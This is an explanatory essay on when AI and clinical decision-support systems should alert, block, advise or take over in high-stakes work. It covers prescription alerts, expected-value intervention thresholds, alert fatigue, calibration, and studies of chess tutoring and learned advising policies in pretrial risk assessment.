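# When AI should intervene in high-stakes human work and when it should only advise

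## The forms of intervention, from silence to taking control

An AI system that assists with high-stakes work can do more than give advice. Hospital software can warn a doctor about a prescription or block it, and software in a car can sound a chime or apply the brakes. An *intervention* is anything such a system does without being asked that interrupts, blocks, redirects or replaces what a person is doing. An *advisory system* gives information or recommendations that the person can ignore without penalty or extra effort. Each system has an *intervention policy*, the rule that determines whether, how and when it acts in each situation.

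The subject is older than machine learning. Engineers working on remotely controlled undersea vehicles were ranking degrees of automation in the 1970s, and hospitals have long used software that checks prescriptions. Designers in all these settings find it difficult to make a system act often enough to prevent harm, but not so often that it wastes people's time and they learn to ignore it.

### One prescription, seven responses

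Suppose a doctor is about to order amoxicillin, a kind of penicillin, for a patient whose record lists a severe penicillin allergy. The ordering software has access to the record. It could do any of the following:

1. Stay silent. The order goes through, and a pharmacist or nurse catches the problem later, or nobody does.
2. Answer if asked. The doctor types a question about allergies and gets a reply.
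3. Show a quiet flag, such as a coloured mark beside the drug's name, which the doctor can pass over without touching it.
4. Force an acknowledgement. A window covers the order until the doctor clicks. This is an *interruptive alert*, a message the person must look at or acknowledge before going on.
5. Block the order. This is a *hard stop*, which prevents an action until someone meets a condition or another person approves.
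6. Call a colleague, for instance by sending the order to a pharmacist.
7. Change the order, replacing amoxicillin with an antibiotic from another family. This is a *takeover*: the system itself carries out the action, as a car does when it brakes.

Hospitals also use forms between these. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* describes one kind of prompt, the pre-filled default, in which the order form opens with three, five or seven days of opioids already entered. The doctor can change the number. *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records* covers three studies of "restriction of choice", in which hospitals removed a test or order from the menu. No message appears, so a doctor may never notice that the system intervened.

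Sources define "hard stop" differently. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* uses the term for a block on a dangerous order, which can take a call to a pharmacist or specialist to lift. The North Carolina study uses it for any prompt that requires a response, which would include a single click. A reported result for "hard stops" can therefore describe either the fourth or the fifth response on the list.

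### Four questions inside the word "advisory"

Forms of intervention differ in who starts the exchange, whether work stops, who decides, and whether anyone can undo the step. These are separate questions, but people tend to treat them as one by calling a system advisory as long as a human signs the order.

| Response | Who starts it | Does work stop? | Who decides | Can the doctor reverse what the system did? |
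|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nobody | No | Doctor | Nothing to reverse |
| Answer on request | Doctor | Only if the doctor chooses | Doctor | Yes, by ignoring it |
| Quiet flag | System | No | Doctor | Yes, by ignoring it |
| Forced acknowledgement | System | Yes, for a click | Doctor | Yes, apart from the lost seconds |
| Block | System | Yes | The rule, or whoever can lift it | Only by the route the designers built |
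| Call to a colleague | System | For the colleague, and perhaps the doctor | Depends on local rules | No, the colleague already knows |
| Changed order | System | No | System | Yes, if the doctor notices in time |

The forms of intervention can't be ranked on a single scale from mild to severe. Rewriting a doctor's order takes away their decision without interrupting them, while an alert they must click through interrupts them but leaves the decision with them.

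Help that comes only on request is weakest against mistakes people do not know they are making. A doctor who has overlooked an allergy, for example, has no reason to ask about it. People can also ask for too much help. In a 12-week programme described by INSEAD Knowledge, researchers randomly assigned more than 200 chess students to different versions of an AI tutor. Students who could call on the tutor at will improved by 30%, while those who received only automatic help at moments the system chose improved by 64%, according to Knowledge at Wharton. This was a study of learning, and a doctor with a sick patient has different aims, but the result is evidence against assuming that it is always safe to let the person decide when to get help.

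A system can interrupt people without taking the decision away from them. The software in *Translation of evidence into kidney transplant clinical practice* showed physicians a pop-up when a drug was contraindicated or its dose needed changing, but they could proceed anyway. In *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, clinicians responded much more to interruptive alerts than to alerts that let them keep working. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 22 people who use or manage interruptive alerts at a Boston hospital. Clinicians there accepted being interrupted for a serious risk but wanted something gentler for the rest.

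Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, studied a Shanghai eye, ear, nose and throat hospital where software intervenes at several levels, which differ in how much they leave to the doctor. The software checks outpatient and emergency prescriptions against written rules, and in 2024 it flagged 123,914 of them, just under 5%. At the "reminder" level, the doctor gets a notice and can issue the prescription unchanged. At the "warning" level, the doctor must revise the prescription or type a reason for keeping it. At the "mandatory" level, the doctor cannot issue the prescription without revising it. The share of flagged prescriptions that were never issued was 0.99% for reminders, 54.2% for warnings and 96.91% at the mandatory level.

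Those figures probably overstate the effect of the form of intervention alone, because the three levels covered different prescriptions and doctors cared far more about some objections than others. They let 98% of prescriptions stand when the objection was that the drug did not suit the diagnosis, but only about a third when it concerned dose or frequency. "Irrational" means only that a prescription broke a rule; the study did not measure harm to patients. Still, the jump from 1% to 54% is large, given that a warning leaves the doctor formally as free as a reminder does and only makes refusing slightly harder.

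At the same hospital, it can be hard to say who makes the final decision, because pharmacists review prescriptions but a determined doctor can still override them. When a pharmacist is online, the pharmacist reviews the doctor's typed reason. If the pharmacist does not respond within 30 seconds, the prescription goes out, as happened in 295 of 1,384 reviews. Doctors rejected 60 of the pharmacists' 220 objections, and 58 of those 60 prescriptions still went out.

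The fourth question, whether the step can be undone, applies to both the person's action and the system's. A doctor can cancel the amoxicillin until the patient swallows it, which leaves time for a quiet flag now and a pharmacist's check later. A driver about to hit a pedestrian has no such time. If the system substitutes another antibiotic, the doctor can easily reverse the change on screen, but only after noticing it.

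### The older scales of automation

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) gives the best-known ranking of these forms, a scale of ten levels. At the lowest level, the person does everything. Further up, the computer offers options, then suggests one, then carries it out if the person approves, then carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At the highest level, the computer acts and ignores the person.

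Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work into four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. This improves on giving a system one overall level of automation. No single level would fit the amoxicillin case, because the software finds the allergy and compares it with the drug entirely by itself, while the doctor chooses and acts.

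Even so, much of the amoxicillin case fits a single scale badly. A quiet flag and a pop-up with the same wording are at the same level because both suggest one option, although only the pop-up stops work. The hard stop has no obvious level because the computer neither chooses nor gives a treatment, yet it prevents the doctor from proceeding. The scale leaves out the pharmacist entirely. The scale probably fits badly because it describes tasks a machine might take over from a person, whereas many interventions come from a machine that watches a person do a task that remains theirs.

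A recommendation can also end up higher on the scale than its designers intended. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that designers often automate a decision they meant to support. If the answer appears before a doctor has thought about the problem, the doctor is left only to check it. Their argument is conceptual, but an experiment with chess players bears on it.

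### Signals that direct attention and signals that prescribe an action

An *attention signal* marks a decision as important without recommending an action, as in "check this patient's allergies." An *action signal* prescribes what to do, as in "order azithromycin instead." Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared the two in *Action vs. attention signals for human-AI collaboration* (2025), which they summarise in *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* (INSEAD Knowledge). About 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of them with official master titles, played full games. The software revealed the best move at certain critical moments in some games, flagged the same kind of moment without naming a move in others, and gave no help in the rest.

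Both signals were better than no help. Action signals helped more with the current move, but afterwards the players made more mistakes and took longer to decide. Attention signals, which only told players to look harder, gave a smaller immediate gain but led to better play in the moves that followed. For expert players, attention signals delivered over 70% of the benefit of action signals, while weaker players gained less from them.

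Poulidis and colleagues attribute the worse play after a correct move to reduced effort and a broken train of thought, and call it the "uncharted waters" effect. Another possibility is that the best move leads to positions the player cannot handle. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) built a chess assistant around that idea in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*. While a standard engine rates a move by assuming perfect play will follow, their assistant rates it by the expected result when this particular player makes the remaining moves. It estimates that result using a model trained on 256 million positions from online games. In a test with 20 players and 600 games, the assistant's moves significantly improved the results of low- and mid-skill players, and for strong players it matched the engine.

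The two explanations call for different remedies. If people put in less effort when told what to do, the system should draw their attention to the problem and let them think. If the difficulty is that advice puts them in an unfamiliar position, the system can still prescribe an action, provided they can follow through on it. For example, a doctor who accepts an unfamiliar substitute drug must then get its dose and monitoring right. The studies do not settle how much each explanation contributes. Neither concern matters much when there is no time to think, and Poulidis and colleagues favour action signals for a pilot who has to avoid a mid-air collision.

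### The two errors and the terms for them

A *needless intervention* occurs when the person was doing fine. Aviation engineers call it a nuisance activation. One clinician told Khan and Schnipper about allergy alerts for acetaminophen, a common painkiller, in patients who had taken it six times during their latest hospital stay. A *missed intervention* is a failure to intervene when the person needed help, as when the amoxicillin order goes through without an alert because nobody entered the allergy.

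Telling the two apart requires judging what the right action was. In April 2024 pharmacists at the Shanghai hospital rewrote the dosing rule for a children's nasal spray. Flags for that spray rose from between two and four a month to 3,022 in May. Either the old rule had been missing thousands of bad prescriptions or the new one was flagging thousands of good ones. Doctors dropped 85% of the flagged spray prescriptions, which favours the first explanation, though some may have found it quicker to comply than to argue.

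*Positive predictive value* is the share of a system's alarms that are correct. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, 105 of 1,799 medication alerts, or 5.8%, were both appropriate in content and relevant to the patient. The measure does not count missed interventions, so a system that almost never acts can score very well.

*Alert fatigue* is the decline in people's response to alerts after many needless ones. A high override rate is a typical but ambiguous sign of it. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors in a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts. The most common reason they gave was that they would monitor the patient as recommended, which may be good medicine.

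*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. For example, a doctor who has just heard a patient mention a penicillin allergy might still sign an order for penicillin because the system showed no alert. Parasuraman and Riley call this kind of overreliance "misuse" of automation.

The *intervention threshold* is the probability that help is needed above which acting is expected to do more good than staying silent. *Silent deployment* means running a system on live cases and recording what it would have done, without showing it to anyone. *Override* is the person's power to cancel or overrule what the system does or recommends. Some writers call this power *intervention*. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026), for example, uses the word for a human pausing an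 automated process, taking it over or rejecting its result.

### Why evidence from rule-based systems still counts

The Shanghai checker, the kidney-transplant alerts and several of the other most closely studied systems run on rules that people wrote. The four questions don't depend on how the software reached its conclusion. A pop-up takes the doctor the same few seconds to deal with whether a lookup table or a neural network produced it, and a long run of false alarms gives people the same reason to stop reading. Findings about how people respond to interruptions, blocks and defaults should therefore carry over reasonably well to AI systems.

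Findings about how often rule-based systems are wrong carry over much less to learned models. Software that can read the whole chart might detect that the patient has taken the painkiller six times without trouble, which one of the Boston clinicians asked for. But written rules are easier to repair. The Shanghai pharmacists could find the one rule about nasal spray, rewrite it on a known date and count what changed, whereas a learned model seldom has a single line to edit.

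## The expected value of intervening

An intervention policy must specify how likely an error has to be before intervening does more good than harm on average. Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, set out the standard rule in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the software can start a step of the work.

### LookOut and the twelve principles

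Horvitz tried the idea out in LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft Outlook. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule a meeting or check their calendar. It used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. At low probabilities LookOut did nothing. In a middle range it asked whether the user wanted help, and at high probabilities it opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to edit or discard. If it couldn't tell which day a message referred to, it showed the whole week.

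Horvitz also measured how long people read a message before opening the calendar themselves. They took longer with longer messages, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with those. Users could set both thresholds. LookOut never shipped, according to Mutlu's university course slides, *AI as Design Material*, but features such as Gmail's event detection follow the same pattern.

Most of Horvitz's twelve principles improve one of the quantities in the rule. A system can better estimate whether someone wants help if it allows for its own uncertainty, remembers recent exchanges and keeps learning from the user. Its help is worth more if it automates only what people can't easily do by hand and lets them refine the result. Needless help does less harm if it comes when the user isn't concentrating, is courteous, and is easy to start, stop and dismiss, and if the system attempts less when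 it is unsure. The other two state the rule itself, that a system should weigh expected benefits against expected harms and ask the user a question when the answer would settle an important uncertainty.

Wrongly opening a calendar is a small nuisance, but Horvitz also considered uses with higher stakes. In *Reflections on Challenges and Promises of Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (2007), he imagined software that follows conversations between pilots and air-traffic controllers and warns them or delays the next step when they have misunderstood each other. The motivating case was the 1977 collision at Tenerife, which killed 583 people.

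### Deriving the threshold

Let $p$ be the probability that the person wants help, given everything the system has observed. The system can act or stay silent, and the person may or may not want help. Each of the four outcomes has a utility, a number for how good it is:

| | Help wanted | Help not wanted |
|---|---|---|
| System acts | $U_1$ | $U_2$ |
| System stays silent | $U_3$ | $U_4$ |

The expected utility of each choice is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by how likely they are:

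$$EU(\text{act}) = p\,U_1 + (1-p)\,U_2$$

$$EU(\text{silent}) = p\,U_3 + (1-p)\,U_4$$

On a graph with $p$ along the bottom, each of these is a straight line. Silence is better at $p = 0$, where the person certainly doesn't want help, and acting is better at $p = 1$. The lines therefore cross once in between, at the intervention threshold, $p^*$. Setting the two expressions equal and collecting terms gives

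$$p^*(U_1 - U_3) = (1-p^*)(U_4 - U_2)$$

The bracket on the left is the benefit of a needed intervention, $B$: how much better things go when the system helps someone who wants help than when it stays silent. The bracket on the right is the cost of a needless intervention, $C$. Solving for the threshold,

$$p^* = \frac{C}{C + B}$$

The probability threshold for intervening depends only on the ratio of $B$ to $C$. If a needed intervention does nine times as much good as a needless one does harm, the system should act whenever $p$, the probability that intervention is needed, exceeds 10%.

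This formula already existed in medicine. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic version as $1/(1 + B/H)$, the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat. $H$ is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't have the disease. Replacing $H$ with $C$ makes the two formulas identical.

### Why most alarms are false when errors are rare

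Suppose prescribing software checks 1,000 orders, of which 20 (2%) contain a serious error. The software has 90% sensitivity, meaning it flags 90% of the bad orders, and 90% specificity, meaning it leaves 90% of the good ones unflagged. It therefore flags 18 of the 20 bad orders and 98 of the 980 good ones. This means 18 of its 116 alarms are correct, a positive predictive value of 15.5%.

So about five out of six alarms from a 90% accurate detector are wrong. Good orders outnumber bad ones 49 to 1, so false alarms on a tenth of the good orders outnumber correct alarms on nine-tenths of the bad ones. The proportion of correct alarms depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of cases that contain an error. With the same detector, half the alarms would be correct on a ward where 10% of orders are wrong, but fewer than one in a hundred would be correct where 0.1% are wrong.

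Aviation has the same problem. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), note that well over half the alarms from some air-traffic conflict detectors may be false. Designers add to the problem by setting detectors to sound on weak evidence, since they usually assume that a miss is worse than a false alarm. That assumption is often right. An alarm that is usually wrong can still be worth having, depending on how 15.5% compares with the threshold.

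### Warning the doctor or changing the order

The unit of harm here is one needless alert, which wastes a few seconds, so $C = 1$. An error that reaches the patient does 100 units of harm. If doctors heed 20% of alerts, a correct alert prevents 20 units on average, so $B = 20$ and the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%. An alarm that is right 15.5% of the time is well above this threshold.

The software could instead take over and change the order itself. That prevents the error every time, so $B = 100$. But a needless takeover gives a patient a worse drug than the one the doctor correctly chose. If that harm is 50, the threshold is 50/150, or 33%, and the alarm's probability of being right is well below that.

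Now go back to the alert and suppose that doctors heed only 5% of them. $B$ drops to 5, the threshold rises to 16.7%, and the alert stops paying too. Over the 1,000 orders the totals are:

| Response to each alarm | $C$ | $B$ | Threshold | Gain from 18 correct alarms | Loss from 98 false alarms | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert, 20% heeded | 1 | 20 | 4.8% | 360 | 98 | +262 |
| Alert, 5% heeded | 1 | 5 | 16.7% | 90 | 98 | −8 |
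| Takeover | 50 | 100 | 33.3% | 1,800 | 4,900 | −3,100 |

The evidence is the same in every row, so whether a detector is good enough depends on what the system will do when it raises an alert. The first two rows differ only in how doctors respond, and that is enough to reverse the decision. The break-even point is a heeding rate of about 5.4%. In the Saudi hospital where doctors overrode 92% of drug-interaction alerts, the heeding rate was perhaps 8%, if overriding an alert meant ignoring it.

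Horvitz and Barry included the human response in an expected-value calculation in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (1995). They worked on software for the NASA engineers who monitored the Space Shuttle's engines from the ground. They valued each piece of information on the screen by weighting how good each action an engineer might take after seeing it would be by the probability of that action. They also accounted for the time it takes to read. Under this method, accurate information that doesn't change what a trainee does has no value, and its value is negative if reading it delays a good response.

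The prescription example assumes that every error does equal harm, every alarm is equally likely to be right, and nobody catches errors later. If a pharmacist would have caught half the errors anyway, $B$ for the alert falls to 10 and its threshold rises to 9.1%, which the alarm's probability of being right still exceeds. The example also assumes that doctors never give in to a false alert. If they heeded 20% of false alerts, and each good order they changed did 10 units of harm, the average harm from a false alert would be 3 instead of 1. With $B$ still at 20, the threshold would then be 13%, and the alert would be only just worthwhile. The example omits the seconds a doctor spends on a correct alert, but counting them would only lower $B$ from 20 to 19.

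Before an AI takes over, it should also be compared fairly with the person it would replace. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) offers a way to decide whether a human or a machine should respond to a failure, using the rates of misses and false alarms for both, the costs, and the prior probability of failure.

### Asking first

LookOut can also ask before acting, and this option has its own line on the graph. Asking someone who doesn't want help is usually less annoying than acting for them, so the line for asking starts higher than the line for acting. Asking someone who does want help is a little worse than simply helping, so it ends lower. If the line for asking rises above the other two, it does so in the middle, and the single threshold becomes two. The system stays silent below the first threshold, asks between the two, and acts above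 the second.

The alert in the prescription example already works much like a question, because the software proposes a change and the doctor decides. If doctors heed 20% of alerts, an alert's value relative to silence is $21p - 1$, and a takeover's is $150p - 50$. The alert is better than silence when $p$ is above 4.8%, and the takeover is better than the alert when $p$ is above 38%. A takeover is better than silence above 33%, so a designer who compares only those two will choose a takeover between 33% and 38%, where an alert is better. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to any number of options by drawing a line for each and choosing whichever is highest.

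Doctors face the same three-way choice when they can order a test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease, a "testing" threshold and a higher "test-treatment" threshold. A doctor should withhold treatment below the first, treat without testing above the second, and test in between.

Tang, Cao and colleagues show that the information a question provides can justify the bother of asking only if some answer would change what happens next. It also helps to know what kind of uncertainty the assistant has. *What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?* (2026) suggests that when a question wouldn't resolve the uncertainty, the assistant might keep observing or choose an action that is easy to reverse.

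Sometimes the system can find the answer without interrupting anyone. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can search for missing information or ask a busy human. The best policy is to ask only after a set number of searches have failed. That number grows with the penalty for asking. The agent asks at once when the penalty is 1.5, after three failed searches when it is 8, and after six when it is 60. This suggests that prescribing software should search the chart for an old allergy test before it interrupts the doctor to ask about one.

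### Time pressure and reversibility

Horvitz gives two cases that change $B$ or $C$ but don't need a new formula. If the user is in a hurry, going without help does more harm, so $B$ rises and the threshold falls. If the user is concentrating on another task, unwanted help is more disruptive, so $C$ rises and the threshold rises too.

Delay can instead raise the threshold, because $B$ shrinks as treatment loses its value with time. Horvitz and Rutledge, in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (1991), built a program called Protos that decided how long to analyse an emergency patient's case before recommending treatment. In one case, it had to distinguish a life-threatening breathing problem, which needed dangerous ventilation therapy, from a minor one. It stopped after 20 seconds and recommended against ventilation. When Horvitz and Rutledge reduced the penalty for delay,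 it reasoned for 40 seconds and reached the same answer.

These two effects of time are compatible. Urgency makes silence expensive, which favours acting, but only while there is still something to save.

The value of an alert also depends on when the person would have noticed the problem without it. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel applied this to email in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (1999). They estimated how much a message's importance would decay before the user next checked the inbox, subtracted the loss that would occur even with an alert, and compared the difference with the harm of interrupting the user. An important message may not justify an alert if the user is about to check the inbox anyway.

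A warning usually needs less evidence than a takeover, but time pressure in an emergency can reverse this. Suppose people can react in time to only 1% of warnings. With the other values unchanged, $B$ for the warning falls to 1 and its threshold rises to 50%, while the takeover's threshold stays at 33%. Warning earlier would give people more time, but Jones notes in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* that earlier collision warnings are more often false alarms.

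Reversibility mostly affects $C$. If doctors could spot and undo a needless takeover so easily that $C$ fell from 50 to 5, the takeover's threshold would drop from 33% to 4.8%, the same as the alert's. The takeover would also do far more good than the alert, because it prevents every error it catches. When the person's own mistake is reversible, $B$ is smaller, because an AI that stays silent now can still step in later with better information.

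### Disputed costs and unreliable probabilities

The obvious complaint is that the 100 is made up. In practice, such numbers can rest on little evidence. Horvitz and Rutledge measured the harm of delayed treatment by asking what risk of instant, painless death would be equally bad, and the emergency physician who answered was one of them. Another doctor, or a patient, might have answered quite differently.

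Many decisions stay the same even when people disagree widely about how harmful an error is. If the alarm is right 15.5% of the time and 20% of alerts are heeded, the alert is worth giving as long as an error is more than about 27 times as harmful as a needless alert. If a needless takeover is still counted as 50 times as harmful as a needless alert, the takeover is better than silence only when that ratio for an error exceeds 272. Two people could therefore disagree tenfold about the harm of a prescribing error and still both choose the alert over the takeover. Designers can't avoid these judgments by picking a threshold directly because, as Horvitz observes, a chosen threshold implies utilities whether or not anyone writes them down. A hospital that issues an alert at a 1% chance of error is treating the benefit of a correct alert as 99 times the harm of a needless one.

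Bad probabilities are, I think it is fair to say of the published evidence, a more serious practical problem than disputed costs.

The formula works only if the probabilities are *calibrated*, so that about 15% of the cases the system rates at 15%, for example, are errors. Someone who mistook the detector's 90% accuracy for a 90% chance of error would expect each takeover to gain 85 on average, when it would lose about 27.

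In *PRISM*, Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested a cost-based threshold for an assistant that offers unrequested help with coding, writing and daily tasks. With the model's raw probabilities, this threshold did worse than a plain cut-off of 50%. It caught 39% of the moments when help was called for, compared with 92% for the plain cut-off, and a larger share of its offers were needless. After they trained the model to estimate the probabilities and then corrected its estimates, the full system did better than the plain cut-off had. Other AI models did most of the judging of whether a user would have wanted help, though they agreed with human judges 89% of the time. It is sensible to check calibration before trusting a calculated threshold, and to use a simple fixed one until then.

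Checking is hard because the feedback is lopsided. Tang, Cao and colleagues point out that a system gets feedback when people reject its bad suggestions, but not about whether they needed help when it stayed silent. A designer can also count the same risk twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues describe this for blood clots, where doctors diagnose a recurrence by finding the clot that treatment is meant to prevent. For prescriptions, the loss of 100 has to be an average over harmful and harmless errors if $p$ is the chance that an order contains an error, or the loss from an injury if $p$ is the chance of injury.

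### When someone else bears the harm

Horvitz's $p$ is the probability that the *user* wants help. A doctor who orders amoxicillin for an allergic patient wants the order to go through, so on a literal reading the allergy alert is unnecessary. The rule fits a hospital badly because the alert interrupts the doctor but benefits the patient, whereas with a calendar the same person gets both the interruption and the benefit.

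The remedy is to redefine $p$ as the probability that the order contains an error, and to measure $B$ and $C$ by what happens to everyone affected, above all the patient. The medical threshold model works this way, and Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for how much the patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease. In their version, doubling that weight doubles the threshold. The prescription example also measures outcomes for the patient, so an error counts as a loss of 100 even when the doctor is happy with the order.

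Fu and colleagues have their assistant speak only when the user is likely enough to accept, and they count a declined offer as a false alarm. In a hospital, such a system would give the fewest warnings to the doctors who are most confident in their mistakes. Fu and colleagues say that it needs hard safety constraints so that it doesn't suppress critical security warnings. If the calculation of an alert's value includes harm to the patient, a low chance that the doctor will heed the alert still counts against it, but the error remains just as harmful. That is a reason to try something else, such as sending the order to a pharmacist.

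Harm to third parties can also raise the threshold. Mutlu's slides give the example of the Apple Watch, which calls emergency services if it detects a fall and the wearer doesn't respond within a minute. They list the benefit as life-saving and the harm from a mistake as embarrassment, but describe the threshold as high. With those inputs, the formula gives a very low threshold. A higher one makes sense only if the harm also includes keeping an ambulance crew from someone else who needs it.

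Some objections to acting, such as a patient's refusal of treatment, shouldn't give way just because the expected benefit is large enough. Tang, Cao and colleagues deal with this by first ruling out any action that the system has no permission to take or that has too high a chance of severe harm, and then comparing the expected values of the remaining actions.

### People adapt to the policy

The share of alerts that doctors heed depends partly on the alert policy, though the example treats it as a fixed trait of doctors. A policy that is worthwhile when doctors heed 20% of alerts may cause alert fatigue that lowers the rate to 5%, at which point the policy is no longer worthwhile. If 98 false alarms per 1,000 orders caused that drop, the hospital would lose 270 on every later 1,000 orders, far more than the 98 that the calculation subtracts for the seconds lost to false alarms.

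The answer is to choose the policy by its results after people have adjusted to it. Suppose a stricter setting of the detector flags 70% of bad orders and only 3% of good ones. Over 1,000 orders, it produces 14 correct alarms and about 29 false ones. If people heed 20% of alarms, the net gain is about 251, barely less than the original 262, with little more than a third as many alarms. If the stricter setting keeps that rate at 20% but the looser one lowers it to 5%, the net gains are 251 and −8 respectively. Sorkin and Woods (1985) showed mathematically in *Systems with Human Monitors* that, in general, the best setting for an alarm on its own is not the best for the alarm and its human operator together.

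But fewer alarms are not always better. If an alarm often misses things, people can't rely on its silence and have to keep checking for themselves. Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots do a tracking task similar to flying while watching for aircraft on a collision course. They compared an alert that had equal numbers of misses and false alarms with one that had four false alarms for every miss. Pilots complied less with the second alert, as expected, but they judged conflicts more accurately and did better on the tracking task when using it. However, real conflicts were common in this experiment, and 42 of 58 alarms were correct in the basic version of the second alert. Pilots might have tolerated false alarms less if only 18 of 116 alarms had been correct.

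## Advising only when the person is likely to be wrong

Prescribing software that checks only the order and the patient's record will often interrupt doctors who have already dealt with the problem. To avoid this, a system has to predict the answer the person would reach alone, compare it with its own, and advise only when its own is probably better.

In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) tested this idea on a task that US judges face, estimating how likely a defendant is to skip court or commit another crime if released before trial. Data from an earlier experiment gave them reason to think that constant advice was wasteful. People's first estimates were at least as accurate as the algorithm's 66% of the time, and when they were strictly more accurate, seeing the algorithm's estimate made them worse in 32% of cases.

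### How the learned policy works

Each case goes through four steps:

1. The person reads a short description of a defendant, covering age, gender, race, the charge and criminal history, and estimates the risk in steps of 10 percentage points.
2. A risk algorithm, trained on past cases, makes its own estimate without using race or gender.
3. The advising policy takes the description and both estimates, and decides whether to show the algorithm's estimate.
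4. If the policy shows it, the person can adopt it or choose another figure. Otherwise the first estimate stands and the next case appears.

The policy is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Noti and Chen trained it on 6,250 predictions that 250 people had made without help. Because they knew what each defendant went on to do, they could label each prediction by whether the algorithm's was more accurate, which it was in a third of cases. They enlarged the data to 81,058 examples by shifting defendants' ages by up to three years and simulating more human estimates.

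They then set the cut-off at 0.42 so that the policy would advise about as often as advice was needed in the training data. Under the threshold formula, this cut-off also implies that needed advice does about 1.4 times as much good as needless advice does harm.

The policy adapts to each person through their first estimate. In some jobs, the work already produces one, such as a doctor's order for amoxicillin. In others, the system would have to get an answer from people before helping them, which takes time.

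### Five ways of timing the same advice

Noti and Chen randomly assigned 1,096 online workers to five conditions. Each worker judged 50 defendants, for 54,800 predictions in total. The quadratic score is 1 minus the squared error, so an estimated 30% risk of noncompliance scores 0.91 if the defendant complies and 0.51 if not. A false positive is an estimate above 30% for a defendant who complied, and a false negative is an estimate of 30% or less for one who didn't.

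| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | People | Quadratic score | Advice accepted | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 258 | 0.719 | n/a | 52.6% | 36.3% |
| Always, after their own estimate | 220 | 0.770 | 30.5% | 38.0% | 41.8% |
| At random times | 200 | 0.755 | 68.3% | 39.4% | 43.6% |
| When the learned policy chose | 218 | 0.781 | 73.5% | 22.9% | 51.4% |
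| Exactly when it was closer to the truth | 200 | 0.825 | 72.3% | 19.6% | 37.5% |

The learned policy beat constant advice by a small but statistically significant margin, even though people saw the algorithm's estimate in only 37% of cases. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80, and people advised under this policy nearly matched it.

The policy was right about whether to advise 74% of the time, only a modest improvement on the 62.5% that never advising these people would have achieved. About a third of its advice was unnecessary, and it gave no advice in about a third of the cases where the algorithm was closer.

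Perfect timing did much better, but no real policy could match it, because Noti and Chen decided when to give advice by looking up what each defendant had done. If someone estimates a 20% risk and the algorithm's 40% is closer to the truth, the defendant must have violated the terms of release, so the timing of the advice alone reveals the outcome.

The absolute scores are also less impressive than the differences between them. Someone who answered 30% for every defendant, roughly the share who violated their terms, would score about 0.78 or 0.79. The advice may have helped mainly by pulling people away from poor guesses, and less by helping them distinguish between defendants.

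### Why the policy missed more high-risk defendants

The learned policy cut false positives from 38% to 23% compared with constant advice, but raised false negatives from 42% to 51%. People with no advice missed fewer of the defendants who went on to violate their terms.

The way the training data were labelled probably explains much of this. Suppose the algorithm gives a well-calibrated estimate of 30%. If the person says 50%, the algorithm will be closer whenever the defendant complies, which is 70% of the time, so the policy should advise. If the person says 10%, the algorithm will be closer only when the defendant violates the terms. That happens 30% of the time, which is below the cut-off of 0.42, so the policy should not advise. The policy therefore corrects the estimate that is too high but not the one that is too low, even though both are 20 points off and have the same average quadratic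 score.

A designer could avoid this by training the policy to predict how much the advice would improve the score, instead of how often it would come closer. But the policy would still treat the two kinds of error as equally harmful. Among 1,000 defendants of whom 300 violate their terms, the learned policy would produce about 106 fewer false positives and 29 more false negatives than constant advice. Constant advice is therefore better if a false negative does more than about 3.7 times as much harm as a false positive, as a missed drug allergy plausibly does.

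The same tilt complicates another of Noti and Chen's findings, that selective advice preserved a human strength. People working alone estimated a risk of zero in 10.5% of cases, and did better in those cases than on average. With constant advice, they learned to give that estimate only about 2% of the time, but under the learned policy they kept giving it. The policy may have preserved the habit simply because it seldom corrected low estimates.

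### How much of the acceptance came from rarity

People accepted 73.5% of the learned policy's advice and only 30.5% of constant advice. They also accepted 68.3% of advice that came at random times, even though they knew the timing was random. Nearly nine-tenths of the increase over constant advice therefore occurred without skilled timing. Acceptance did not differ statistically significantly among the three kinds of occasional advice.

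Noti and Chen suggest a "scarcity effect", in which people respond more strongly to advice when it is rare. Within the random condition, people who happened to see more advice accepted less of it, though the correlation was modest (−0.23).

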